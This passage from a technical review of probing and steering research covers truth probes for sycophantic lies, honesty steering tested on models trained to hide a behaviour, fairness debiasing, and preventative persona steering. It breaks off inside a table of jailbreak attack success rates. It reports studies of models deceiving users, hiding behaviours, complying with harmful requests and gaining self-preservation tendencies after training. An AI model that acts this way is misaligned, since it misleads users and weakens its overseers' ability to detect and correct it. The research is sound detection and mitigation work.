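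A follow-up by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found an R² above 0.93 in other models, at other layers and on topics unrelated to truth. The paper also explains why. Let s be the gap between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the spread of scores within a class. If the classes are equally large and their scores follow bell curves, then

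AUROC = Φ(s ÷ √2)

weighted cosine ≈ s ÷ √(4 + s²)

For s = 1, these values are 0.76 and 0.45, and for s = 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

The R² of 0.98 is less remarkable than it looks because one of the two probes comes from the test domain and classifies its examples almost perfectly. Any probe that closely agrees with it will also classify most of them correctly. Calculating the weighted cosine also requires labelled examples from that domain, and a developer who has those can measure the AUROC directly. The weighted cosine is a better measure of overlap, but a developer can't use it to predict whether a probe will miss a kind of lie that nobody has collected examples of yet.

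A low ordinary cosine between two trained probes is therefore very weak evidence that they detect different things. This applies less directly to steering vectors made from differences in means, such as those Vennemeyer and colleagues used to compare sycophantic and genuine agreement. These vectors come directly from the activations, so they put less arbitrary weight on dimensions that hardly vary. For difference-in-means probes, the weighted cosine also predicted transfer less well, with an R² of 0.79. Steering can also move activations along dimensions that normally hardly vary, and later layers may still respond to those changes.

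High cosines can also mislead. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared the differences in means for sycophancy and for false statements in six models and got cosines of 0.44 to 0.73. When Pandey repeated the calculation with shuffled labels, the 95th percentile of the cosines was between 0.30 and 0.50, depending on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the real cosine of 0.44 was only slightly above the shuffled-label threshold of 0.38, even though two random directions would almost never have a cosine that high.

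### Whether chat training separates sycophancy from other lies

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The researchers conclude that post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, makes the model represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood. They suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

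The difference is probably real in the Llama models, since a third, smaller one also showed it. In the two Qwen models, it appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more strongly, so it depends partly on how they trained the probes. The comparison is also flawed because base models have not learned to act as an assistant, so a conversation with an expert user is a different task for them. If each version supplied its own sycophantic answers, the researchers also tested the two on different examples. Even 0.74 is a poor score for a lie detector, so truth probes were already missing many sycophantic lies before post-training.

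The proposed link to behaviour is weaker still. Pandey compared Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base model but newer post-training. Sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the overlap between the attention heads most involved in sycophancy and in judging false statements fell only from 79% to 71%. Pandey also trained two smaller models to disagree with users who are wrong. Sycophancy fell by 93% in Mistral-7B and 46% in Gemma-2-2B, but the AUROC of a sycophancy probe on false statements fell by less than 0.03 in both. So a model can become much less sycophantic with little change in how sycophancy and falsehood overlap, which suggests that the overlap doesn't determine how often a model gives in. This doesn't refute Ying and colleagues, whose comparison starts from base models.

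Pandey's probes transferred much better than theirs. A probe trained on sycophancy prompts detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey attributes the difference to the type of probe and argues that ordinary trained probes learn too much that is specific to one task, while difference-in-means probes capture what the tasks share. But according to the paper's appendix, the probe behind these scores was an ordinary logistic regression.

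A more likely reason is that the probes detect different things. Pandey measured activations at the end of the prompt, before the model replied, and labelled each example by whether the *user* was wrong. Such a probe detects a false claim in the text, so unsurprisingly it also works on other false claims. Ying and colleagues measured activations during the reply and used them to detect whether the *model* was giving up its own answer. Both results could be right if the activations encode the user's mistake but represent the model's own false reply differently from an ordinary false statement.

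Two tasks can also share attention heads without responding the same way when those heads are switched off. When Pandey switched off 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, but accuracy at judging factual claims barely changed, from 69% to 70%. If the model needed these heads to judge factual claims, accuracy should have fallen. In Qwen3-8B, switching off the shared heads instead lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points. Accuracy stayed at 50%, which is what guessing would give on true-or-false questions, so it could hardly have fallen.

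### Erasing one kind of truth at a time

If truth directions form a spectrum, it should be possible to isolate some that work in every domain and others that work in only one. Ying and colleagues looked for both by repeatedly training a probe and removing its direction from the activations before training the next. They started with probes trained on all the domains together. The first direction classified 85% of logical statements correctly and did even better in the other domains, and the next few also worked across domains. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, and finally trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of the resulting directions worked well in their own domain but were close to chance in the others.

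A separate experiment used LEACE, a method that removes all the information about a property that a linear probe could use. After information about one kind of truth was erased, new probes for that kind fell to chance, while new probes for the other kinds still worked in their own domains. But some of these no longer transferred to domains where probes for the same kind had worked before the erasure. A probe can therefore seem general because it relies on information that only some domains share.

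The activations therefore contain several separately readable signals of truth, but the number of directions a search finds doesn't show how many mechanisms the model has, as with the refusal cones. The procedure makes the directions perpendicular and removes the shared part before it looks for a specific direction, so a different order of removal could give a different set of directions.

### Why a good reading direction can steer badly

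To test whether the model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues added them to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured

ln P(correct answer) − ln P(wrong answer)

and compared it with its value without steering. Directions for single domains raised it by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The effects are small: the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one rose by about 5% in one case and fell by about 7% in the other. The researchers also report no comparison with random directions.

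The general direction may have failed because it mixes signals that are useful for reading but have different effects when added. Suppose that factual truth varies along one axis and sycophantic honesty along another, at right angles to it. If each kind of example varies along only its own axis, a probe with weights (1, 1)/√2 reads both perfectly. Now suppose that steering by one unit along the factual axis raises the measure above by 0.05, while steering by one unit along the sycophancy axis lowers it by 0.15. One unit along the general direction then changes it by

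(0.05 − 0.15) ÷ √2 = −0.07

The −0.15 figure is invented, but Ying and colleagues did find that the sycophancy direction lowered the measure more than the general one did. They suggest a similar explanation, that probes combine several specific directions and only the specific directions affect what the model does. The choice of test matters too, because factual questions favour directions made from factual data. A test on sycophantic lies might have favoured the sycophancy direction.

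More generally, a direction that reads a property well can steer it poorly, because a good probe gives little weight to noisy dimensions, even if the property changes them a lot. Suppose that honest and dishonest replies differ on average by (2, 1), and that activations within each group have variances of 100 and 1 along the two dimensions. The best linear probe divides the difference in each dimension by that dimension's variance, which gives weights of (0.02, 1). Steering along these weights moves the activation almost entirely along the second dimension, although honest replies differ from dishonest ones mainly along the first.

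Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that the best method for detecting deception in Llama-3.1-8B was not the best for steering it. They steered honest transcripts towards deception and asked the model whether the assistant was being deceptive. On their scale, 1 means that steering changed the model's verdict as much as replacing the transcript with a deceptive one. At the highest strength, the difference in means scored 1.53 and the logistic regression direction only 0.13, even though logistic regression gave the best detector on new datasets. For sycophancy, a difference in means detected best and a trained probe steered best. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that their data contributed to this, because the replies followed a template and differed only near the end. Averaging over the whole reply would then have diluted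 the difference-in-means steering vector.

They also found that changing a model's verdict doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. When they steered towards deception on new datasets, another model's ratings of how deceptive the replies were changed by at most 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise reports that being able to detect deception doesn't always mean being able to control it.

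### Steering towards honesty

Even so, a single honesty direction can have a large effect on behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Llama-3.3-70B, made from 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw, and the affected user asks about it. One version of each scenario told the model to report the mistake truthfully, and the other told it to deflect. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the model's replies and used its direction v, scaled to length 1.

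Their two new methods steer a token only if its component ρ = h·v is below the boundary m between dishonest and honest replies:

steer to target: h' = h + (t − ρ) v

steer to mirror: h' = h + 2α(m − ρ) v

Here t is a target value typical of honest replies, and α sets the strength. Suppose m = 2, t = 5 and α = 1. Both the target method and the mirror method move a clearly dishonest token with ρ = −1 to 5. The target method also moves a borderline token with ρ = 1.9 to 5, but the mirror method moves it only to 2.1.

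The table shows three of the tests. MASK measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says is true. In the game *Among Us*, the researchers steered only the two impostors, who win by lying to the other players.

| Test | No steering | Steer to target | Steer to mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Games won by the crew | 49% | 95% | 80% |
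| MASK honesty score after harmful fine-tuning | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

A fourth test used models trained to hide a behaviour. An investigator using the new methods uncovered it about 80% to 90% of the time, compared with about 40% with an earlier honesty-steering tool.

These results don't contradict those of Ying and colleagues, who measured whether steering helps a model recall facts. A model that answers a trivia question wrongly usually isn't lying, so making it more honest may not help. Herbster and colleagues tested situations where the model had a reason to lie. Their direction was also close to the difference in means, so it probably avoided much of the gap between reading and steering.

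Separate training requires old steering vectors to work on new weights, so the result after harmful fine-tuning is relevant to it. Herbster and colleagues extracted the direction from the original model, and it still worked after fine-tuning on another developer's risky financial data had made the model broadly misaligned. This is only one kind of fine-tuning, and longer training might change the direction more.

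Steering to the mirror largely preserved general abilities, while steering to the target reduced them in Llama, where many tokens in ordinary text fall near or below the boundary. Impostors steered to the target may therefore have lost more often partly because they played worse, so the crew's 80% win rate with the mirror method is better evidence of honesty than the 95% with the target method.

Herbster and colleagues leave sycophancy and refusal to future work. Refusal needs testing because other truthfulness edits made Llama-3-8B answer more harmful requests. Genadi and colleagues' results on sycophancy are discouraging, since steering towards truthfulness hardly changed how often their models gave in to users. But their truthfulness direction came from factual answers, while Herbster and colleagues' came from admitting or hiding mistakes, which may be closer to telling a user something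 unwelcome. Ying and colleagues used the same Llama-3.3-70B model as Herbster and colleagues, so researchers could apply Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector to Ying and colleagues' sycophancy questions and count how often the model still gives up its own answer.

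## Fairness: reducing one bias and changing another

Fairness often depends on comparing replies, while the honesty of a reply depends on that reply and what the model believes. A model that suggests nursing to a woman is unfair only if it would suggest something else to a man with the same interests. Steering changes one run of the model at a time, so it may be poorly suited to this kind of fairness. *DSO*, a paper from Apple on models that read both images and text, reports that current steering methods struggle when fairness requires equally likely outcomes across groups. One of its examples is a model that fails to identify women as doctors.

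### Whether fairness is one property

Researchers use the word "fairness" for at least four different measurements:

- StereoSet compares how probable a model finds a stereotypical sentence and a sentence that contradicts the stereotype.
- BBQ asks, for example, whether a 62-year-old or a 29-year-old forgot a meeting. In half of the questions the text doesn't say, and the right answer is that it can't be determined.
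- Counterfactual tests change only the user's gender, age or race, and compare the model's outputs.
- Safety benchmarks such as Salad-Bench make discriminatory requests and check whether the model handles them properly.

A model can show little of one kind of bias and a lot of another. In *SteeringSafety*, for instance, steering that reduced implicit bias sometimes increased explicit bias.

Some evidence also suggests that different biases share a common component. In *FairSteer*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) used a linear classifier to separate biased from unbiased activations in the middle layers with over 90% accuracy. They made a single steering vector from all of BBQ's categories and applied it only when the classifier detected bias, which improved BBQ scores in six models. But the categories also share a format, and half of the questions have the same right answer, that there isn't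 enough information to tell, so the vector may partly be a direction for declining to guess.

### Targeting one stereotype at a time

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested whether reducing one bias changes others. They applied four debiasing methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of the 160 experiments, they tried to reduce bias about gender, race, religion or profession, then measured all four biases with StereoSet.

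Only two of the methods act on activations. Both ablate a direction, but they edit different numbers of layers. The table also shows how often each method lowered the stereotype score on its own target.

| Method | What it changes | Target score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Logit Steering | Activations at the second-to-last layer | 35% of runs |
| Activation Patching | Activations at the last five layers | 42.5% |
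| Prompt Debiasing | The prompt | 45% |
| BiasEdit | Weights at the second-to-last layer | 72.5% |

The stereotype score is the percentage of examples in which the model finds the stereotypical sentence more probable than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The coherence score is the percentage in which it prefers at least one of these sentences to an unrelated one. StereoSet combines them:

overall score = coherence × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) ÷ 50

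The overall score for the targeted dimension improved significantly in 20.6% of the experiments. Scores for the other three dimensions got significantly worse in about 151 of the 480 measurements (31.5%). At a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about 12 such declines, so it doesn't explain most of them. For example, targeting race lowered the overall score for profession by 3.2 points on average.

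It is less clear that overlap between biases causes the harm. The overall score also depends on coherence, so it can fall even when the model is no more biased. For example, a model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has an overall score of 72. If an intervention lowers coherence to 85 and leaves the stereotype score alone, the overall score falls to 68. Coherence fell in seven of the ten models, most in the small ones. Targeting profession also lowered the overall score for profession itself by 3.16 points, about as much as targeting race did. We would expect this if the methods simply damaged the models. Chand and colleagues don't report ablating random directions as a control.

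The directions are also doubtful. For gender, the researchers contrasted phrases such as "He is" and "She is", which gives a direction for gender, not for stereotypes about gender. Removing it could also remove information the model needs to understand a sentence. They computed the direction from the final layer but also applied it at earlier layers, where the direction for gender may be different. Both activation methods lowered the target score in fewer than half of their runs, so the results provide little evidence about whether the target bias could be changed without changing others.

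Some of the spillovers were beneficial. The three largest of these came from BiasEdit, and coherence rose in two of the three cases but fell by more than 20% in the other. Religion had both the largest beneficial and the largest harmful spillovers. Chand and colleagues take this as a sign that religion is highly entangled with the other dimensions, but they also point out that StereoSet has few examples about it (78, compared with 976 about race). By the same calculation as for the small datasets in *SteeringSafety*, if a tenth of the examples reversed at random, the stereotype score would typically move by about 3.6 points for religion and 1 point for race.

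### Steering towards less stereotyped answers

Steering looks much better in a study that took its vectors from stereotyped and unstereotyped answers. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) made a Mistral 7B vector for each of eight BBQ categories. Each vector came from 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in the letter of the chosen answer. The team added the vectors at layer 13 or 14, around the middle of the network, and tuned the strength for each category.

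Average accuracy on BBQ rose from 52.1% to 65.0%. On CLEAR-Bias, which uses jailbreak prompts to elicit stereotypes, the share of unstereotyped answers rose by 8.3 points. The paper's conclusion gives an average gain of 12.6% across the two benchmarks, but the results in its table average 10.9 points. Bias decreased, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 50.7% to 46.8%. Fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to 27.3%, barely above guessing.

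Siddique and colleagues did not measure whether the vector for one category changes bias in another, which they name as future work. They also did not test refusal, truthfulness or sycophancy. Their results are compatible with those of Chand and colleagues because they measured only the targeted bias and so could not have detected spillovers. On StereoSet, the only benchmark the two studies share, the overall score rose by 4.3 points for gender and 3.0 for race but fell by 4.1 for religion, using a separate vector for each category.

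The BBQ gain may also hide a loss of accuracy on questions that the text settles. Suppose a model gets 30% of the undetermined questions right and 75% of the settled ones, for an average of 52.5%. Steering makes it say "can't be determined" more often, and the two figures become 80% and 50%. The average rises to 65%, but the model now ignores evidence it used before. Siddique and colleagues don't report the two kinds of question separately. The gain on CLEAR-Bias suggests that steering does more than make the model decline to answer, because at least some CLEAR-Bias questions offer only the two groups as answers. But a model that declined to choose may have counted as unstereotyped there as well.

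### Features that affect more than their topic

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), tried to avoid the problem of badly chosen examples by steering with features from a sparse autoencoder. It covers 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or political ideology. For each feature, the researchers varied the steering strength and measured general knowledge, opinions on abortion and immigration, and nine kinds of bias on BBQ. At strengths between −5 and 5, general knowledge held up fairly well for all 29 features.

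One of the features was active in discussions of gender bias. Raising it from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, even though the feature isn't necessarily active in text about age. Similarly, a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself increased them by only 3.9%.

Anthropic explains that the researchers chose features by the text that activates them, but a feature's effect on the output may not match that text. A feature for discussions of gender bias may activate the model's representations of stereotypes, which could lead it to avoid or repeat them.

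Some of the interference was useful. Features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives tended to lower all nine bias scores. Raising the multiple-perspectives feature from 0 to 5 cut age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. These results give some support for a general fairness component, though here too the features may work by making the model less willing to pick a person. The measurements are also noisy, because each probability estimate used only ten samples per question.

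### Fairer activations, less fair outputs

In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found that removing most of the trace of a user's gender from a model's activations made its recommendations less fair in all three cases they measured. This is unexpected because the recommendations could not depend on gender if the activations contained no trace of it.

The researchers asked models to recommend ten films or books based on what a user had liked before. Each user had two prompts, identical except that one said "The user is a woman" and the other "The user is a man". The researchers measured how much the activations differed between the two prompts, as 1 minus their cosine similarity averaged over four layers. They also scored how much the recommendation lists differed, from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common.

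They then took the difference in means between the "woman" and "man" prompts and ablated it at the five layers where the two means differed most.

| | Activation difference | List difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.0032 → 0.0019 | 0.38 → 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.0068 → 0.0009 | 0.40 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.0011 → 0.0001 | 0.36 → 0.76 |

In the larger model, the activation difference fell to about an eighth of its original size, while the lists became twice as different.

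This can happen because gender may affect the output through a direction other than the one from which a probe reads it. Suppose two signals affect a film's score. One is the gender component at the last token of the prompt, which adds 4 for a woman and subtracts 4 for a man. The other comes from the word "woman" or "man", which later tokens can still read through attention. Perhaps because of chat training, this second signal partly corrects the first, subtracting 3 for a woman and adding 3 for a man. The film's score is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, a gap of 2. If a researcher ablates the gender component at the last token, the scores become −3 and 3. A probe can no longer read the user's gender at that token, but the gap has tripled to 6 and reversed.

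The example is invented, but there is gender information elsewhere in the prompt. In Llama-8B, Lu and colleagues found an activation difference of 0.040 at the words that state the user's gender and 0.007 at the last token. Removing a direction fitted to the last token may leave most of the signal at those words.

Ablation might also have increased the list difference by disturbing the model in general, for example by producing more near-ties between films. When films have nearly equal scores, a small difference between the prompts can change their order, and each choice then affects the next. Lu and colleagues don't report ablating a random direction, or comparing prompts that differ in something harmless, such as the user's favourite colour. They also don't report whether the steered recommendations still suited the users. A larger list difference shows that the output depends more on the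 prompt's gender cue, but not that either group got worse recommendations, because two different lists can be equally good.

Lu and colleagues recommend rewording the prompt when the aim is more similar lists. However, they assumed the improvement they list for this, a reduction of about 5%, rather than measuring it. Three further steering results in the same table are also estimates.

### Fairness against privacy

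Fine-tuning, like steering, can make a model less fair. In *The Tug of War Within*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three chat models on 1,000 examples of good answers to questions about privacy, and the models got worse at handling questions about fairness. They tested the models on Salad-Bench, where another language model judged whether each answer was appropriate. They call the share of appropriate answers the model's "awareness" of fairness or privacy.

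Adding an equal number of fairness examples to the training data did not stop fairness from falling below its original level. This result motivated SPIN, a method that sets a few weights to zero without any training. Each cell in the table shows fairness first and privacy second, in per cent. The training columns show results for fine-tuning all the weights.

| | Original | Privacy training | Training on both | SPIN |
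|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 67 / 74 | 36 / 83 | 54 / 79 | 75 / 84 |
| Mistral-7B | 62 / 66 | 53 / 78 | 56 / 78 | 63 / 72 |
| Vicuna-7B | 55 / 38 | 45 / 49 | 40 / 53 | 58 / 44 |
| Llama-2 7B | 74 / 75 | – | 55 / 68 | 77 / 84 |

Fairness may have dropped sharply after privacy training because fine-tuning weakened the models' existing safety training in general, rather than because fairness and privacy conflict. If the two conflicted, adding good fairness examples should have helped fairness, but in Vicuna the score fell further. In Llama-2, training on both lowered both scores. Privacy training also made the first three models worse at handling toxic requests. If fine-tuning did weaken safety in general, the privacy examples probably made up for the loss on privacy. Qian and colleagues don't report fine-tuning on unrelated data, which would have tested this explanation. They also don't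 report training on fairness alone, so we don't know whether it would lower privacy.

### The argument from mutual information

Qian and colleagues justify SPIN with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable tells us about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Let X and Y be the parts of the fairness and privacy representations that are specific to each, and let Z₁ and Z₂ be the parts that are coupled. The paper proves that

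I(X, Z₁; Y, Z₂) = I(X; Y) + I(Z₁; Y | X) + I(Z₂; X | Y) + I(Z₁; Z₂ | X, Y)

The bar means "given that we already know". None of the terms can be negative, so if the last one is positive, removing Z₁ and Z₂ lowers the mutual information. For example, if X and Y are separate coin tosses and Z₁ and Z₂ are both copies of a third toss, the full representations share 1 bit, and removing the copies reduces this to 0.

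The theorem is correct but does little to support the method. Removing part of a representation can never increase mutual information, whether or not the model behaves better afterwards. A model that gave the same answer to everything would have zero mutual information. Besides deleting Z₁ and Z₂, zeroing weights changes what the later layers compute.

Applying mutual information to separate sets of questions is also a problem because it needs pairs of values, such as the height and weight of the same person. If someone picks a fairness question and a privacy question independently, the model's activations on one carry no information about its activations on the other, however many neurons it uses for both. The paper does not say how it pairs the questions. It reports that SPIN lowered an estimate of the mutual information in all four models, but this estimate also depends on how spread out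 the activations are, so it can fall even if the variables were independent from the start.

### What SPIN removes

To find the shared neurons, which in this paper are individual weights, Qian and colleagues compute an importance score:

importance = average of |weight × gradient|

A weight's importance is the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, which approximates how much the model's error on an example would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.04, for instance, has an importance of 0.02. The researchers rank the weights once on fairness examples and once on privacy examples, and select those near the top of both rankings. They exclude any that also matter for general tasks and set the remaining selected weights to zero. In Mistral, this removes at most about 30 weights from a table of 59 million.

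SPIN improved fairness and privacy scores in every model, and general abilities hardly changed. In Qwen2, fairness rose by 8 points and privacy by 10, relative gains of 12.2% and 14.0%. Zeroing randomly chosen weights did not have this effect, so the choice of weights matters. SPIN also worked when the examples contained unfair or privacy-violating answers. This makes sense because the score used to select weights measures how strongly each one affects the reply and ignores whether it makes good answers more or less likely.

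But the improvement may come from more refusals. After SPIN, Qwen2 used phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often on both kinds of question. Refusing is usually a safe response to a request for private data or a discriminatory joke, so refusing more often in general would raise both scores. In that case SPIN improved fairness and privacy through something they share, rather than by separating them. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score well by being oversensitive, but they don't report testing for refusals of harmless requests, and their general benchmarks would mostly miss them.

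### Later evidence on privacy, and preference training

No one seems to have independently replicated SPIN or the fairness–privacy trade-off. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) studies a related problem, in which harmless fine-tuning for helpfulness makes models leak private information while their general abilities stay largely intact. In the original Llama-3-8B, the choice to protect privacy was settled only in the late layers, and fine-tuning suppressed it. The steering vectors for common sense were similar before and after fine-tuning, but those for privacy diverged in layers 25 to 31 and pointed in opposite directions at the last layer. Using the old privacy vector there could therefore steer the fine-tuned model away from protecting privacy. The honesty vector of Herbster and colleagues, by contrast, survived fine-tuning, so developers have to check each vector again after training.

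Ordinary preference training, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, can also move these properties in different directions. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested its effect on toxicity, stereotypes, ethics, truthfulness and privacy. The training did not reliably improve all five, and it often had the opposite of the intended effect. Because the preference data was general-purpose, this result could reflect which answers people happened to prefer rather than a conflict between the properties. To investigate this, the researchers adapted a method that estimates how much individual training examples affect each property. A developer could use these estimates to look for examples that improve one property but worsen another.

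## Sycophancy and hallucination vectors used during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data often contains traits that a developer doesn't want, such as flattery or invented facts. Preventative steering is meant to keep a model from learning such a trait by adding the trait's vector during training and removing it afterwards. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Early tests covered the trait and general knowledge, but not refusal. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues also measured refusal and found that refusal could change far more than the trait did.

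### Extracting a persona vector

A persona vector is a difference in means for a character trait, which an automated pipeline extracts from a description of the trait. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the steps:

1. Write five pairs of system prompts, where one prompt in each pair tells the model to show the trait and the other tells it not to. Also write 20 questions that are likely to bring the trait out.
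2. Have the model answer every question under every prompt, which gives 200 answers.
3. Have a second model score each answer for the trait and for coherence, and discard answers that are incoherent or don't do what their prompt asked.
4. At each layer, average the activations over the tokens of each answer, and take the difference in means between the answers with the trait and those without it.

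Like any difference in means, the vector also contains whatever else differs between the two sets, which could matter a great deal for hallucination. When a question has no known answer, a model that hallucinates invents one, while a model told not to hallucinate presumably admits that it doesn't know. The hallucination vector would then point partly from declining towards answering. Son and colleagues found that the directions for admitting ignorance and for refusing unsafe requests overlap strongly, so a hallucination vector may well point away from refusal. Tang and colleagues don't report the cosine between the hallucination vector and the refusal direction.

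Refusal can also prevent a vector from being extracted. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b, but the model refused to write any evil answers, so there was nothing to average. However, a vector extracted from a fine-tuned variant worked in the original model.

Some persona vectors remain usable after much further training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from OLMo-3-7B after less than 1% of its pretraining. These vectors still steered the finished chat model, even though their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3.

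### Adding a trait so that the model doesn't learn it

During fine-tuning, preventative steering adds the trait's vector, multiplied by a strength c, to the activations at one or more layers. An invented example shows how adding an unwanted trait during training can keep the model from learning it. Suppose a model's activations have a component of 2 along the trait's direction, and the model predicts the training data best when this component is 8. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply 8, and the finished model shows the trait. If the vector adds 6 during training, the component is already 8, so training leaves the weights' contribution at 2. The component returns to 2 when the developer removes the vector. If the vector adds 9, the total is 11, and training lowers the weights' contribution to −1, so the finished model shows less of the trait than the original did.

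Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) made a very similar measurement in *Shifting the Gradient*, where they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on answers full of malicious advice. Training raised the average component along the evil vector by 5.7 without steering and lowered it by 7.0 with preventative steering at c = 2. The evil score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 91.7 without steering, 33.3 at c = 2 and 2.8 at c = 9. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, so the reduction depends on the vector's direction.

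This explanation is incomplete. Grant and colleagues also trained a steered model while deleting the part of the training signal that lies along the evil vector. In the invented example, that deletion would leave the weights' contribution at 2 with or without steering. In the real model, steering still gave much of its protection. After one epoch, the evil score was 43.2, compared with 23.6 for ordinary preventative steering and 90.0 for no steering.

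Preventative steering can also interfere with learning harmless behavior. In another version of the evil data, every answer was in capital letters. The model trained without steering wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, while the model trained with the evil vector at c = 2 wrote 50.8%. Capitals were related to evil only because the two occurred together in the training data.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a similar tension in *Inoculation Adapters*, which compared several ways of learning one trait from a dataset without learning another. Across nine pairs of traits, methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly usually kept less of the wanted one. Preventative steering was among the better existing methods, but the confidence intervals were wide.

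### Why its developers recommended it

The main alternative is to fine-tune normally and subtract the trait's vector whenever the model runs. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two on a task where hallucination is a side effect of learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff. The model has no basis for either a new fact or an invented one, so learning new facts may also make it more likely to make things up.

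Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also increased hallucination. Subtracting the hallucination vector afterwards brought hallucination back to its original level but cut accuracy to 37%. Preventative steering resulted in the same level of hallucination with 79% accuracy. Subtracting the vector afterwards also lowered MMLU scores substantially, while preventative steering hardly lowered them.

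Chen and Arditi also used preventative steering on ordinary medical data that doesn't teach any of the traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual levels to about zero. MMLU scores again changed little, but neither experiment tested refusal.

### How training on one trait changes others

Preventative steering would be more modular if each trait's vector blocked only that trait. Grant and colleagues tested this with evil and sycophancy by applying each trait's vector while training on data for the other. The table shows the final score for the trait in the training data.

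| Trait in the training data | No steering | Evil vector | Sycophancy vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 91.7 | 44.5 (c = 1.5) | 81.4 (c = 5) |
| Sycophancy | 94.1 | 59.2 (c = 5) | 56.2 (c = 1.5) |

The evil vector gave substantial protection against sycophancy, though it needed a much larger coefficient than the sycophancy vector did. The sycophancy vector gave little protection against evil even at that larger coefficient. The two vectors have similar lengths, so a difference in length doesn't explain the asymmetry. The cosine between them can't explain it either, because it is symmetric.

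Grant and colleagues predicted the asymmetry before training by checking which way the training signal would push the activations. Adding the evil vector made the signal push against both evil and sycophancy, while adding the sycophancy vector made it push against sycophancy but still towards evil. The check isn't fully reliable. It gave a favourable result for the hallucination vector in Qwen2.5-7B, but preventative steering with that vector only lowered the hallucination score from 99.3 to 86.0.

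Training a model on one trait also changes others, even without steering. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 24 traits, one at a time, using 50 example answers per trait, and measured all 24 after each run. They also tried reinforcement learning and two kinds of prompting. Across all the methods, the other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the target trait.

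Training a model to be cooperative also made it more willing to help users harm someone, by 0.84 standard deviations, and training it to claim that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10. These figures are averages over the three models, and both increases appeared in all three. But each combination of trait, method and model had only one run, and the example answers can contain hints of other traits. Supervised training and reinforcement learning had rather different side effects for the same traits, with a rank correlation of 0.42, so the side effects must depend on the training method as well as the trait.

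Many of the changes had little to do with the chosen trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, compliance with harmful requests rose by an average of 0.56 when the researchers trained on other traits, and by 0.15 even with neutral data that should not have taught any trait. So much of the effect of training for cooperation may come from fine-tuning in general. Hunter and colleagues found that training tended to move this model back towards its base version, from before chat training. Models mostly learn to refuse during chat training, so we would expect this shift to weaken refusal.

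### Measuring refusal after preventative steering

Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on sycophantic answers and, separately, on hallucinated ones. During fine-tuning, they added the matching sycophancy or hallucination vector at a single layer, testing 13 strengths from 0 to 3, and they removed it before evaluation. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and the unsafe half of XSTest.

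The table compares HarmBench attack success rates without steering and at c = 3, and shows how much of the trait remained at c = 3. Without steering, trait scores were between 89% and 100%.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hallucination data and vector** | | | |
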